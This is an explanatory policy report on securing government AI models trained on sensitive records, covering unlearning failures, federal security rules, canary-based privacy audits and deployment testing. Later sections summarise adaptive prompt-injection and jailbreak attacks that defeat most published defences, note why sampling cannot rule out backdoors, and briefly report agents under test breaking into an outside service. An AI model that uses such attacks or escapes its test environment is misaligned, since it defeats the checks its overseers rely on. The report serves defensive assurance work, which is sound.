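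The unlearned information comes back because the model's weights are rounded. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, an original weight of 0.42 and an adjusted weight of 0.40 both become 0.4, and the adjustment disappears. *QUAIL* (2026) found that more than 99.9% of weights rounded to the same value before and after unlearning with standard methods. An agency that rounds a model's weights so that it can run on a drone could therefore bring back a secret it had removed.

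Newer results are more mixed. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that compression brought back removed knowledge with every gradient-based unlearning method it tested, but by only 0.06 to 0.07 on its scale. Unlearning with the method in *KUDA* (2026) still held after compression to 8 bits and to 4 bits. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the SimNPO method scored 0 on one measure of retained material before compression and 71 after, while a related method rose only from 0 to 5. The original model, with no unlearning, scored 94 after compression. The weakness is therefore fixable, and an agency can check for it by compressing its own model and testing again.

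### Retraining and repeated questions

Brief retraining is a harder test. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, used unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology and hacking knowledge from Llama 3.1 8B, then retrained 11 of the resulting models for a short time. The results fell into three groups:

| Effect of unlearning | Methods | Accuracy regained on the removed subjects |
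|---|---|---|
| Hardly changed the model | 3 | Almost none, as little had been lost |
| Changed the model but left general text largely unaffected | 5 | 6 to 30 percentage points |
| Wrecked the model | 3 | About 1 point or less |

No method in this test both preserved the model and fully resisted retraining. An agency that looked only at the last column might choose a method that destroys its model.

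*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that retraining a model on harmless examples about other people or things could restore unlearned answers if the examples had the same format as the removed material. Government reports follow strict templates, so an agency that removed a source's name from a model and then continued routine training on new reports might accidentally restore the name.

The latest unlearning methods resist retraining better. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) retrained models on a tenth of the material that had been removed. With one version of the new method, the material stayed almost as hard to extract as from a model that had never trained on it.

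Asking a model the same question repeatedly can also recover unlearned knowledge, without any change to the weights. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a news article about plans to renumber a Polish bus route to Hel from 666 to 669. After unlearning, three models gave irrelevant text as their most likely answer, but each produced 669 in at least one of 64 randomly sampled answers. Across most of the methods and tests, leaks rose sharply with the number of attempts. The team's own unlearning method leaked almost nothing in 128 attempts on a set of invented biographies.

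The bus example also shows that such tests are hard to interpret. Even a model trained without the article produced 669 once in 64 attempts, presumably by guessing a number close to 666. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some retraining tests may teach the model the missing knowledge again instead of uncovering it. They conclude that current tests can both overstate and understate how well unlearning works. Retraining results may therefore exaggerate how much knowledge had stayed in the weights. The compression results are harder to dismiss, because rounding the weights gives the model no new information.

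### A withdrawn file and a leaked name

Suppose an agency learns that a file in its training data belonged to a compartment most of the model's users cannot see. Retraining without the file is the only method that removes its influence from the new model by design. This is practical if the agency trained a separate adapter for each compartment, because it then has to retrain only the affected adapter.

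The agency also has to destroy the old model. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, showed that an attacker with both versions can use the difference between them to recover what the agency removed. Their attack favours words that the old model considered more likely than the new one does:

log q = log p_new + w × (log p_old − log p_new)

Here p_old and p_new are the two models' probabilities for the next word, and w is greater than 1, which exaggerates the difference between them. The attacker knew the first half of each removed passage and tried to reproduce the rest. On one dataset, using both versions instead of the old one alone raised the share of passages recovered exactly from 10.1% to 22.4% for Phi-1.5, a small model, and from 38.4% to 43.8% for Llama 2 7B.

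A foreign intelligence service that stole a model before the withdrawal would therefore have a reason to steal its replacement. Withdrawing many other files at the same time to hide this one might not help much, because Wu and colleagues found that the amount of material removed made little difference to the attack.

The agency should also keep its original training data in a secure archive. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that a trained model and the file to be removed are not always enough to work out what the model should become. For example, a toy model that stores only the largest number in its data would store 9 for both {3, 9} and {5, 9}. If someone withdraws the 9, the model should store 3 in the first case and 5 in the second, but it has no record of which dataset it was trained on. A model designed to forget on request may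 therefore have to retain more about its training data, when the agency wants it to retain less.

A source's name is a more urgent problem because unlearning cannot take back answers that users have already seen. The agency would have to withdraw the model at once, search its logs for anyone who might have received the name, and decide whether the source is still safe. Approximate unlearning could reduce the chance of another leak while the agency trained a replacement. It would be reckless to keep the model in service just because it did not give the name in a test, since it might still reveal the name after compression, routine training or a few dozen more questions.

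### The case for partial protection

Most of these measures are cheap compared with training, and they work better together. For example, masking 99% of the names first would cut the estimated 200 leaks from a dataset of 100,000 rarely repeated names to about two. The real number could be higher because masking software is more likely to miss unusual names, which may also be the easiest to recognise in an answer.

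Even weak differential privacy may help in practice. In the experiment with invented capitals, GPT-2 trained without noise learned facts that appeared once in each pass through the training data. With ε = 30, which guarantees practically nothing, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass before the model learned it. An agency that chose such a setting would have no proof that its secrets were safe, but an attacker would probably find fewer of them.

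Whether fewer leaks are enough depends on the data. For a veterans' hospital, cutting the number of patients whose details a model reveals from 200 to two would be a large improvement, though the hospital would still be accountable to those two. For an agency that runs human sources, exposing two of them could get both killed.

Partial protection can also do harm if it persuades officials to include data they would otherwise have left out. If an agency adds its source files to a training set because it plans to use differential privacy, it takes on a risk it would have avoided entirely by excluding them.

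## What do federal security rules require, and what do they leave out?

Before a federal agency puts a computer system into service, a senior official must accept its security risk in writing. An AI model trained on sensitive data needs this approval, called an authority to operate, just as a payroll database does. The official relies on a check of the system's controls, which are the measures that protect it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote most of those controls for systems that, unlike a trained model, keep information in separate records.

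### How an agency approves a system

Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) fine-tunes a model on old benefit claims so that it can draft letters to veterans. The department would take the system through five main steps:

1. Categorise. Officials rate how much harm would follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity (protection against tampering) or availability. Each rating is low, moderate or high.
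2. Choose controls. NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, contains more than 1,000 security and privacy measures, and a companion document gives a standard list for each rating. The agency can adjust the list.
3. Assess. Once engineers have put the controls in place, assessors examine records, interview staff, test the system and report any weaknesses.
4. Authorise. A senior official reads the results and grants the authority to operate, refuses it or attaches conditions.
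5. Monitor. The agency keeps checking the controls and reassesses the system after significant changes.

Civilian agencies give the whole system the highest of its three ratings:

system rating = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

If VA rated confidentiality and integrity moderate and availability low, the system's overall rating would be moderate, meaning a failure could do serious harm. A high rating means the harm could be severe or catastrophic, including loss of life.

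The official can sign even if the assessors found weaknesses, as long as the remaining risk seems acceptable. The value of the decision therefore depends on what the assessors looked for.

A trained model is harder to assess because the assessment covers a defined set of machines and software, and a commercial base model was trained outside that boundary, where the assessors never saw the process. In an outline of its planned AI security guidance, NIST (2026) assumes that developers inside and outside the boundary analyse threats in the same way. An agency can check whether a vendor did this analysis only if the vendor shares its evidence.

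Monitoring is harder because another round of fine-tuning can add thousands of facts to a model's weights without changing any program or setting. NIST warns in the outline that even minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour. It asks agencies to analyse the effects of changes to data as well as software, but does not specify how much retraining should lead to a new assessment.

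### Cloud services and national security systems

FedRAMP, a government-wide programme for cloud services, lets agencies share one assessment of a service instead of each repeating it, though each agency still authorises its own use. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, FedRAMP and federal purchasing rules also require contractors to apply SP 800-53. The Pentagon adds its Impact Levels. These approvals cover the service as the provider offers it, so they provide little information about a model that an agency later fine-tunes there on its own records.

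NIST's mandatory standards do not apply to national security systems, which include those that handle classified information or support intelligence and military command. The Committee on National Security Systems, a body of officials from several agencies, sets the rules for these systems. It keeps the three ratings separate, which allows 27 combinations, and adds requirements for classified information. But it uses the same SP 800-53 catalogue, so a gap in the catalogue can affect classified systems too.

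In September 2025, the Pentagon announced a faster replacement for its version of the approval process, with more automation and continuous checking. These changes could find a missing software update sooner, but they would not detect a name the model had memorised unless someone added a check for that.

### Three controls that assume separate records

Access enforcement requires a system to give people only the information they have permission to see. In VA's claims database, software checks a clerk's permissions whenever the clerk opens a file. An assessor can test this by logging in as a clerk and trying to open a forbidden file. Software can also check whether a clerk may use the fine-tuned model, but not which of the model's memorised facts the clerk may see. The assessor has no file to try to open, and could record the control as satisfied because the login works.

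Media sanitisation requires an agency to erase storage devices before it discards, reuses or releases them. A technician can overwrite a disk from the claims database and read it back to confirm that nothing remains. This works just as well on a disk that holds a model's weights if the agency wants to destroy the whole model. But if VA has to withdraw one veteran's file, erasing every disk that held the file does not remove what the model learned from it. If VA wants to give the model to a university, it needs to erase the sensitive facts and keep the rest, which no technician can do and then confirm by reading the weights.

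Flaw remediation requires an agency to find and correct faults, test the corrections and install security updates within a set time. When a database has a flaw, the vendor usually issues an update, and a scanner can confirm the new version number on every machine. If the model starts revealing a veteran's diagnosis, there is no faulty line of code to correct. VA could filter the answer or retrain the model, but retraining may change other answers, and a new version number would not show that retraining had removed the diagnosis.

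NIST's outline lists access enforcement among the controls that might need AI-specific advice, but gives no advice on it yet. The list, which NIST calls incomplete, does not include media sanitisation or flaw remediation. Agencies still have to apply both, because they are on the standard list for moderate systems, but must work out for themselves what these controls mean for a model.

Other controls in SP 800-53 fit models better. The outline proposes differential privacy, output filters, records of where data came from, and limits on personal information in training data. It also covers a control against exfiltration (unauthorised removal of data), which comes closest to addressing extraction attacks. NIST suggests testing whether an attacker could plant data that helps extract more of the training set, and testing more often when the data is more sensitive. The exfiltration control is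 not on the standard moderate list, so an agency would have to choose to add it.

NIST applies the exfiltration control to models in use and under maintenance, but not to models in training. It reasons that exfiltration may have less impact during training, when ordinary IT measures may prevent it. That may be true for a company's maintenance data, but when an agency trains on sensitive records, theft during training could do the most damage because the thief could take the original documents as well as the model.

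### NIST's unfinished AI guidance

NIST is adapting SP 800-53 to AI through overlays, which select, add or reword controls for a particular kind of system. Its August 2025 concept paper proposed overlays for five use cases, including language models, AI agents and the work of AI developers. At the time, NIST aimed to publish a first draft for public comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025.

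In January 2026, NIST released the annotated outline instead and moved the target to the quarter ending in June. On 20 October, it renamed the project to comply with the president's order on "Super Intelligence". In early December, the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed no public draft of any overlay. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

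The first overlay covers predictive AI, so it would not help much with language models. Its two examples are forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants. The language model overlay comes next, followed by one for developers. The outline assumes that each system is rated moderate, although exposing some government records could lead to deaths. NIST says it will revisit that assumption. The overlays will be optional for agencies, as is the NSA and CISA guidance on AI data.

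NIST published its finished taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2 E2025), in March 2025. It gives attacks such as data poisoning and membership inference common names and numbers, and describes ways to reduce them. The overlay team starts with an attack, looks for SP 800-53 controls that counter it, notes which of them agencies should already have in place, and tailors the controls to each use of AI. The outline quotes the taxonomy's warning about extraction: "the more the attacker knows, the more they can extract". An assessor can use the taxonomy as a list of attacks to consider, but it does not set an acceptable level of leakage.

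A separate draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is meant for managers who plan an organisation's security. It sets priorities for protecting AI systems, using AI in defence and resisting attacks that use AI, and is not intended to replace existing frameworks. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026, but in mid-November its *Cyber SI Profile* page gave the project's status as "Reviewing Comments".

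NIST also published draft guidance on AI data centres in 2026, SP 800-239, and took comments until 25 September. The draft covers access, computing and storage for both training and finished models. It divides responsibility among the data centre's operator, its customers and the model's owner, but focuses mostly on the operator. Responsibility for a government model would need to be divided carefully, because a company could own the base model while the agency owned everything the model learned in fine-tuning.

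### What the White House guidance omits

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells civilian agencies how to use and buy AI. Its two main memoranda, M-25-21 on use and M-25-22 on purchasing, date from April 2025. Neither applies to national security systems.

GAO audited this guidance in March 2026. In January 2025, it had brought together 12 experts, three each from federal agencies, universities, non-profit groups and industry, who identified 13 challenges in protecting privacy when using AI. GAO set aside three that OMB could not reasonably address, such as gaps in the law, and checked whether five OMB documents addressed the other ten. It judged that OMB had fully addressed two (staff skills and the ability to expand AI systems with privacy protections in place) and partly addressed the other eight.

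One of the eight is how to audit a model that contains sensitive information. OMB requires testing before deployment for uses it calls high-impact. If an agency cannot inspect a vendor's model, it must test the model another way, such as by asking it questions and studying the answers. OMB also warns agencies not to assume that a model carries the same confidentiality risks as its training data. But GAO found no specific advice on how to avoid exposing sensitive data during the audit. Exposure is a risk because an auditor checking for leaked diagnoses needs to know the real ones, and the test results may then contain them.

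A use of AI counts as high-impact when the model's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects, such as whether someone receives a benefit. A model that only drafts routine letters might not qualify, even if it was trained on millions of medical files.

GAO also examined how agencies can separate sensitive data from the rest of an AI system. OMB tells agencies to keep track of the datasets they use, but does not explain how to store them so that the sensitive parts stay separate. GAO recommended that OMB issue guidance or help agencies share information on this. Storing sensitive records separately would help an agency leave them out of a training run.

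The experts also wanted shared test facilities for agencies and standard measures of how AI affects privacy. OMB did not comment on the draft audit. GAO assessed only written guidance on personal information, so its findings do not cover classified data or show how well any agency protects a particular model.

### Testing the AI that agencies buy

An agency can require tests in its contract with a vendor, but many agencies do not know which tests to ask for. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) draws on interviews with officials at five agencies and a review of 13 purchases at four of them, along with 44 related contracts and agreements. Officials at all five agencies had trouble choosing test methods. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex.

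Some contracts left gaps in testing or data protection. The Federal Emergency Management Agency bought an AI planning tool through an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long, and then could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. VA officials working on benefit claims found that the department's standard security terms did not protect veterans' information well enough, and began to write better ones.

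OMB tells agencies that run independent tests to use data that the vendor cannot access and that closely resembles the data the system will handle. This works well for accuracy tests, because a vendor with access could train its model on the test questions. A leakage test also needs items that were in the training data. If the vendor trained the model, it may have seen those items, so the agency would have to plant some without telling the vendor which they were.

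GAO also found good practice at the Pentagon's Maven programme, which uses AI to find possible targets in images. Maven gave several vendors small contracts and tested their products before committing to larger ones. But GAO studied purchases at four agencies, and none of them systematically recorded what it had learned, so other agencies might never hear about a contract term that had worked at one. All four agreed to change their policies.

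### The June executive order and the defence act

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, deals mainly with AI as a hacking tool. It tells agencies to strengthen their networks and directs security officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. Developers may choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence and has no clause on models trained on government data.

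More secure networks would make such models harder to steal. But a model that passed the hacking tests because it was poor at breaking into computers could still reveal its training data.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme will miss developers who decline to take part. It also warns that collecting details of models and security flaws in federal systems could attract attackers.

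The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, deals more directly with the security of the Pentagon's own AI. Section 1512 requires a department-wide AI security policy that includes protection against AI-specific threats, according to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*. Section 1513 requires security standards for contractors that develop, run, store or host AI for the department. These standards must cover insider threats, data poisoning and tampering, and the Pentagon must write them into its purchasing rules or take similar action (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*).

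| Deadline | Requirement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | Committee on advanced AI | Act, section 1535 |
| 1 June 2026 | Team to oversee the assessment of AI models | Act, section 1533 |
| 16 June 2026 | Department-wide AI security policy | Act, section 1512 |
| 16 June 2026 | Progress report to Congress on contractor standards | Act, section 1513 |
| 2 July 2026 | Directives on defending civilian agencies' systems | Executive order |
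| 1 August 2026 | Classified hacking tests and voluntary access scheme | Executive order |
| 31 August 2026 | Report on AI threats and security measures | Act, section 1512 |
| 31 January 2027 | Report from the committee on advanced AI | Act, section 1535 |
| 1 June 2027 | Standard method for assessing AI models | Act, section 1533 |
| 1 January 2028 | Assessments of major AI systems in use | Act, section 1533 |

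Outsiders cannot easily tell which of the 2026 deadlines the government met. By 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material showing whether the committee on advanced AI existed, though the act did not require an announcement. The June progress report was to go to congressional committees. The executive order's hacking tests are classified, and the order does not require the government to report its progress publicly.

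The assessments due in 2028 may also miss some of the riskiest models. They are mandatory only for systems with at least 500 users a year in the department, and they exclude systems still in research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues warn that very powerful systems could fall below that threshold. A model trained on one tightly held compartment could also fall below it, because few people have access to such a model. A pilot project to train on classified data could avoid mandatory assessment as long as it remained a pilot.

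### Existing controls, new controls or less process

NIST provides the best argument for relying on existing rules. It describes its approval process as technology neutral and says agencies can apply it to any information system "without modification". AI runs on ordinary computers, so an agency that limits access, updates its software and reads its logs will prevent many attacks. Many problems with AI products have involved familiar failures, such as stolen keys, excessive permissions and coding errors, and new controls would not help an agency that neglected the existing ones.

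But NIST has also argued for guidance specific to AI. Its concept paper, quoted in Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025), describes AI risks as "distinct from traditional software", particularly for training data and model integrity. In a later report on incident response, quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST warns that conventional procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. NIST plans to update its main incident guidance to cover training data and models.

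The advocacy group ARI, which lobbied for the defence act's contractor standards, argues in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that vendors have a commercial reason to protect against model theft and data poisoning if the Pentagon buys only from companies that do.

These positions conflict less than they appear to. Existing controls can protect the files, accounts and computers around a model if agencies apply them properly. But as the three controls show, they do not deal adequately with what the model has learned, so agencies also need additional controls for that.

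The strongest objection to new rules is that they could deprive the government of useful tools. VA officials told GAO that a standard contract can take two years to award, by which time the product is no longer innovative. Delay can also weaken security, because staff without an approved tool may paste records into a public one. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that "speed wins" and judged moving too slowly a greater risk than imperfect alignment (models that do not fully behave as intended). A presidential memorandum of 5 June then gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so they could adopt the most advanced models quickly.

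In Section 1513, Congress requires the Pentagon to weigh the security benefits of its contractor standards against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Basumallik and colleagues expect the department to favour speed, and they urge Congress to check that the comparison is rigorous. Lawfare describes more agreement on cybersecurity than on other safety questions, noting that Hegseth's definition of responsible AI includes secure use. A House committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act addresses both security and speed, with one section on reporting AI incidents and another on deploying models rapidly.

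The cost of new rules depends on how many systems they cover. A requirement to test for leakage could apply only to models trained on sensitive data, which would exempt most office chatbots. Agencies can act before NIST finishes its overlays, because SP 800-53 already lets them add controls to the standard list. The official responsible for VA's letter-writing model could refuse to approve it until the department had tried to extract veterans' records from it. That official would still have to decide how much leakage to accept, since neither SP 800-53 nor OMB's guidance sets a limit.

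## What should be tested before deployment, and what can the tests prove?

The official who has to approve VA's letter-writing model needs evidence that it will not reveal veterans' records. Security specialists call such evidence "assurance" and distinguish it from the protections themselves, such as masking names before training. A measurement of how many names the finished model still reveals would be assurance.

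Tests can show that a model leaks, but they give much weaker evidence that it does not, because testers can try only a tiny share of the questions users and attackers could ask. Before seeing any results, the agency should decide which ones would stop deployment. Otherwise it will be tempted to set the limit just above the model's score.

### Eight steps

| Step | What it measures | Result that should stop deployment |
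|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the adversaries | Who could attack, and with what access | A plausible attacker whom no later test represents |
| 2. Plant canaries before training | How strongly the model memorises made-up records | Canaries as common as the real secrets rank near the top of the possible alternatives |
| 3. Attempt extraction, with queries and with the weights | How much real training data comes out | Any item that could cost a life, or more of other data than the official agreed to accept |
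| 4. Probe across clearance levels | Whether users can get material that is closed to them | One confirmed case |
| 5. Search for backdoors | Behaviour that depends on a trigger | A trigger that nobody can explain |
| 6. Red-team the deployed system | Whether skilled people can defeat its filters, permissions and limits | An attack that reaches restricted data or sends it out |
| 7. Attack the infrastructure | Whether intruders can reach the data, weights or logs | A working route to any of them |
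| 8. Repeat after every update | Whether a change has undone earlier results | Any result that would have stopped the first version |

Canaries are made-up records that must be in the data before training starts, so an agency that decides to use them afterwards must train the model again. The choice of attackers to test against also comes early because it determines the other tests. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list seven kinds. For VA's model, these would include a clerk who types a few questions, an employee who automates thousands, and a stranger who hides instructions in a document attached to a claim. Others could tamper with the training data, supply a corrupted adapter, alter the model's software or abuse an administrator's account. One person can also combine several roles, for example by starting as an ordinary user and then planting a document.

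### Measuring memorisation with canaries

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in a collection of financial news and trained a small language model on it. They then computed the model's probability for every nine-digit number that could have ended the sentence, and ranked all one billion of them. They call their measure of memorisation exposure:

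exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted canary)

The planted number ranked first, so its exposure was

log₂(1,000,000,000) − log₂(1) ≈ 29.9 − 0 = 29.9

If it had ranked 1,000th, its exposure would have been about 19.9. Each extra point halves the number of guesses an attacker would need. A number the model had never processed would typically fall in the middle of the ranking and have an exposure of 1.

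The model gave the planted number about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit. But the planted number began with 2, and the model's most likely first digit was 0, so a tester who had the model finish the sentence by always taking the most likely next digit would have missed it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses the same comparison on fine-tuned models because it can detect slight memorisation that generated answers do not reveal. The comparison requires the model's probabilities, so an agency that fine-tunes through a vendor's service should make sure the contract gives testers access to them.

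The maximum exposure depends on the number of alternatives. If any of 500 foreign officials could be a source, the maximum is about 9.0, and a model that ranked the right name 20th would have an exposure of 4.6. At a score of 9, an attacker could identify the source on the first guess but would still need about two million guesses to find a nine-digit number.

Google used the method on Smart Compose, a feature that suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on the messages of millions of users. The team inserted canaries between 1 and 10,000 times into a training set of about a billion word sequences. The rarest canaries showed no measurable memorisation, and even 10,000 copies raised exposure only to 10. By contrast, a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorised a canary after four copies. An agency's fine-tuning set is likely to be closer in size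 to the translation data.

The wording of the canaries also affects the result. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, fine-tuned a Google model with 12 billion weights on the Enron emails. They wrote 6,000 canaries of each type, planted half and kept the other half for comparison. Each canary's score was the change that fine-tuning had made to its probability:

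score = log P(canary | fine-tuned model) − log P(canary | base model)

Strings of random tokens gave weak signals unless the team repeated them 30 times. The strongest signals came from odd but mostly grammatical text, which the team produced by making a language model choose less likely words than usual. An agency that planted only random strings could therefore underestimate how much its model memorises.

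Mitchell and colleagues also tested synthetic data. They had the fine-tuned model write 100,000 artificial emails and trained a fresh model on them. They then attacked the fresh model and could still complete a significant number of the original canaries. Attacks on the fine-tuned model itself worked much better, so releasing only synthetic data gave some protection.

Carlini and colleagues plant the canaries in a separate test model, trained with the same settings as the real one. Mitchell and colleagues prefer to plant them in the final training run, which avoids a second run and measures the model that people will use. This is probably the better choice for a hospital. An intelligence agency has a reason to train the separate model, because if the deployed model repeated a canary, an analyst could mistake an invented source for a real one.

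### Checking a claim of differential privacy

A vendor may promise that it trained a model with differential privacy at a certain ε. An auditor can check the promise by trying to tell models that trained on a canary from models that did not. The true positive rate is the share of the first group that the auditor correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of the second group flagged by mistake. If the promise holds, the first rate cannot be much higher than the second. The auditor's results therefore set a minimum for ε:

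ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate)

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, tried this on a published method for training models to read handwritten digits. Its developers claimed ε = 0.21, which would allow a ratio of only about 1.23 between the two rates. The auditors trained 100,000 models on the standard data and another 100,000 with one mislabelled image added. They correctly flagged 4,922 of the models with the image and wrongly flagged 174 of those without it. After a very cautious allowance for chance, the rates were at least 4.491% and at most 0.274%:

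ε ≥ ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274) ≈ 2.79

The true value was therefore at least 13 times the claimed one. The proof behind the method was sound, but the programmers had divided by the batch size one time too many, so the code added far too little noise. They accepted the finding and began to correct the code. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that they could have exposed the error with 1,000 models, in about eight hours on one processor.

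Nobody can afford to train a large language model 1,000 times. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replaced many runs with many canaries. They flip a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, train once, and then guess how each coin landed. If δ is negligible, no method of guessing can be right more often than

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

For ε = 2, the limit is about 88%. An auditor who made 1,000 guesses would expect at most 881 to be correct, give or take about 20. If 950 were correct, the vendor's claim would be false, and ε would be at least about 2.7.

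The researchers audited an image-recognition model with a proven upper limit of ε = 4 and found a minimum of 1.8. The true value could be anywhere between 1.8 and 4. A better attack might raise the minimum, so a low audit result does not confirm a vendor's claim. Mitchell and colleagues likewise call low measured leakage necessary but often insufficient, and recommend also using formal methods such as differential privacy.

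Audits like these can detect a fault but not locate it. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) ran privacy software twice with the same random numbers, on two datasets that differed by one record, and compared the runs step by step. They found 13 privacy violations in 12 open-source libraries. An agency should run both kinds of check on its training software. It should also plant some canaries ten times each, because a guarantee for single records gives little assurance about a source who appears in ten reports.

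### What 3,000 clean answers prove

Testers can use canaries to estimate what a model memorises, but they also have to look for the real records. Some testers should only be able to query the model, while those simulating a thief should have its weights and rank candidate names. Both groups need to compare their results with those for similar records outside the training data, to account for lucky guesses.

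For the clearance tests, the agency can plant a different canary in each compartment and log in with every combination of permissions that its staff hold. If a canary from the China compartment appears on an Iraq analyst's screen, either the model or the permission software has failed. The test should use the real login system, because a coding error there would expose documents no matter how well the engineers trained the model.

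Suppose testers put 3,000 typical questions to the model and no answer reveals anything restricted. If p is the true share of answers that leak, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^3000. Setting that to 5% gives the highest leak rate that the test leaves possible with 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

A service that answers a million questions a day could then leak about 1,000 times a day. A million questions a day is plausible for a large agency. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) reports that GenAI.mil has had more than 1.7 million users.

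| Questions with no leak | Highest leak rate still possible | Leaks a day at a million questions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The real rate may be far lower, even zero. But to rule out more than one leak a day, the agency would need three million answers without a leak, and people or software would have to check them all. If the checking software missed half of all leaks, every rate in the table would double.

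These figures also assume that the test questions resemble the ones staff will ask. They do not apply to an adversary, who can choose the questions. Suppose one odd request always makes the model reveal a source, and ordinary users make that request once in ten million questions. A spy who works out the wording can learn the source by asking once, but a test of 3,000 randomly chosen user questions has only about a 0.03% chance of including that request.

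### Why sampling cannot rule out a backdoor

A backdoor is the extreme case of this problem. A model with a backdoor can behave identically to one without it except when the input includes a certain phrase. Unless testers happen to use that phrase, their results can't show which model has the backdoor, however many questions they ask.

Testers cannot try every possible trigger, but they can try likely ones, such as classification markings, and run backdoor scanners. Finding a trigger is a good reason to reject the model. If testers find none, the agency needs other grounds for confidence, such as knowing who trained the base model and on what data, and limiting the damage the system could do if it misbehaved.

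### Attackers who adapt

Red-teamers act as attackers and try to defeat a system by any means the test's rules allow. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examines how much this differs from replaying old attacks, using 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's rules). Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

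Nasr and colleagues designed their attacks around each defence. Their software proposed an attack, observed how the system responded, changed the wording and tried again. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. The results for five that target prompt injections were:

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to concentrate on it | Above 95% |
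| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist examples of attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to filter out attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions taken | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Standard attacks from an existing test set had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. One of the new attacks presented the malicious action as a routine step that the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, so repeating the user's request did not help.

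More than 500 people also competed online to break the defences. On a selected set of tasks, they collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. An agency that uses only automated attacks could therefore miss weaknesses that people would find.

The researchers gave the attackers favourable conditions, including plenty of computing power and access to some filters' confidence scores. An insider at an agency would usually have fewer advantages. The 12 defences relied on instructions, training, filters or hidden checks. None was a conventional permission check, which keeps a document away from the model, so the study does not show that such checks fail. It does provide strong evidence against trusting a filter to guard a secret that the model already holds. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

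They recommend telling human red-teamers how the defences work, and they argue that an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". An agency should therefore ask how many people tried to break the defences, for how long and with what knowledge. If a team finds nothing in two days, that is weak evidence of what a foreign service could find in a year.

AI has made attacks on the infrastructure faster. Mythos, for example, found flaws in classified systems within hours. An agency can use such a model to look for routes to the agency's own model weights and training data, but it then needs to contain the test. After agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face in July, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these include running agents on single-use machines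 with tightly limited network access, and expecting agents to find and exploit any mistakes in the set-up. The practices do not count actions caused by a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor as "control incidents", so an agency needs a separate plan for those.

### Tests that mislead

Even careful researchers make mistakes when they test language models. For *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), 15 reviewers checked 72 papers on language models and security, from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, for nine common pitfalls. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls found in them. Some pitfalls affected only part of a study and others were hard to avoid, so a pitfall does not necessarily make a paper's conclusion wrong.

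Several of the nine would matter to an agency:

- Testing a different model. Evertz and colleagues found that a model's version and degree of compression changed its resistance to jailbreaks. A test of the commercial ChatGPT may therefore say little about the government's copy, and a test of the full model may not hold for a compressed one.
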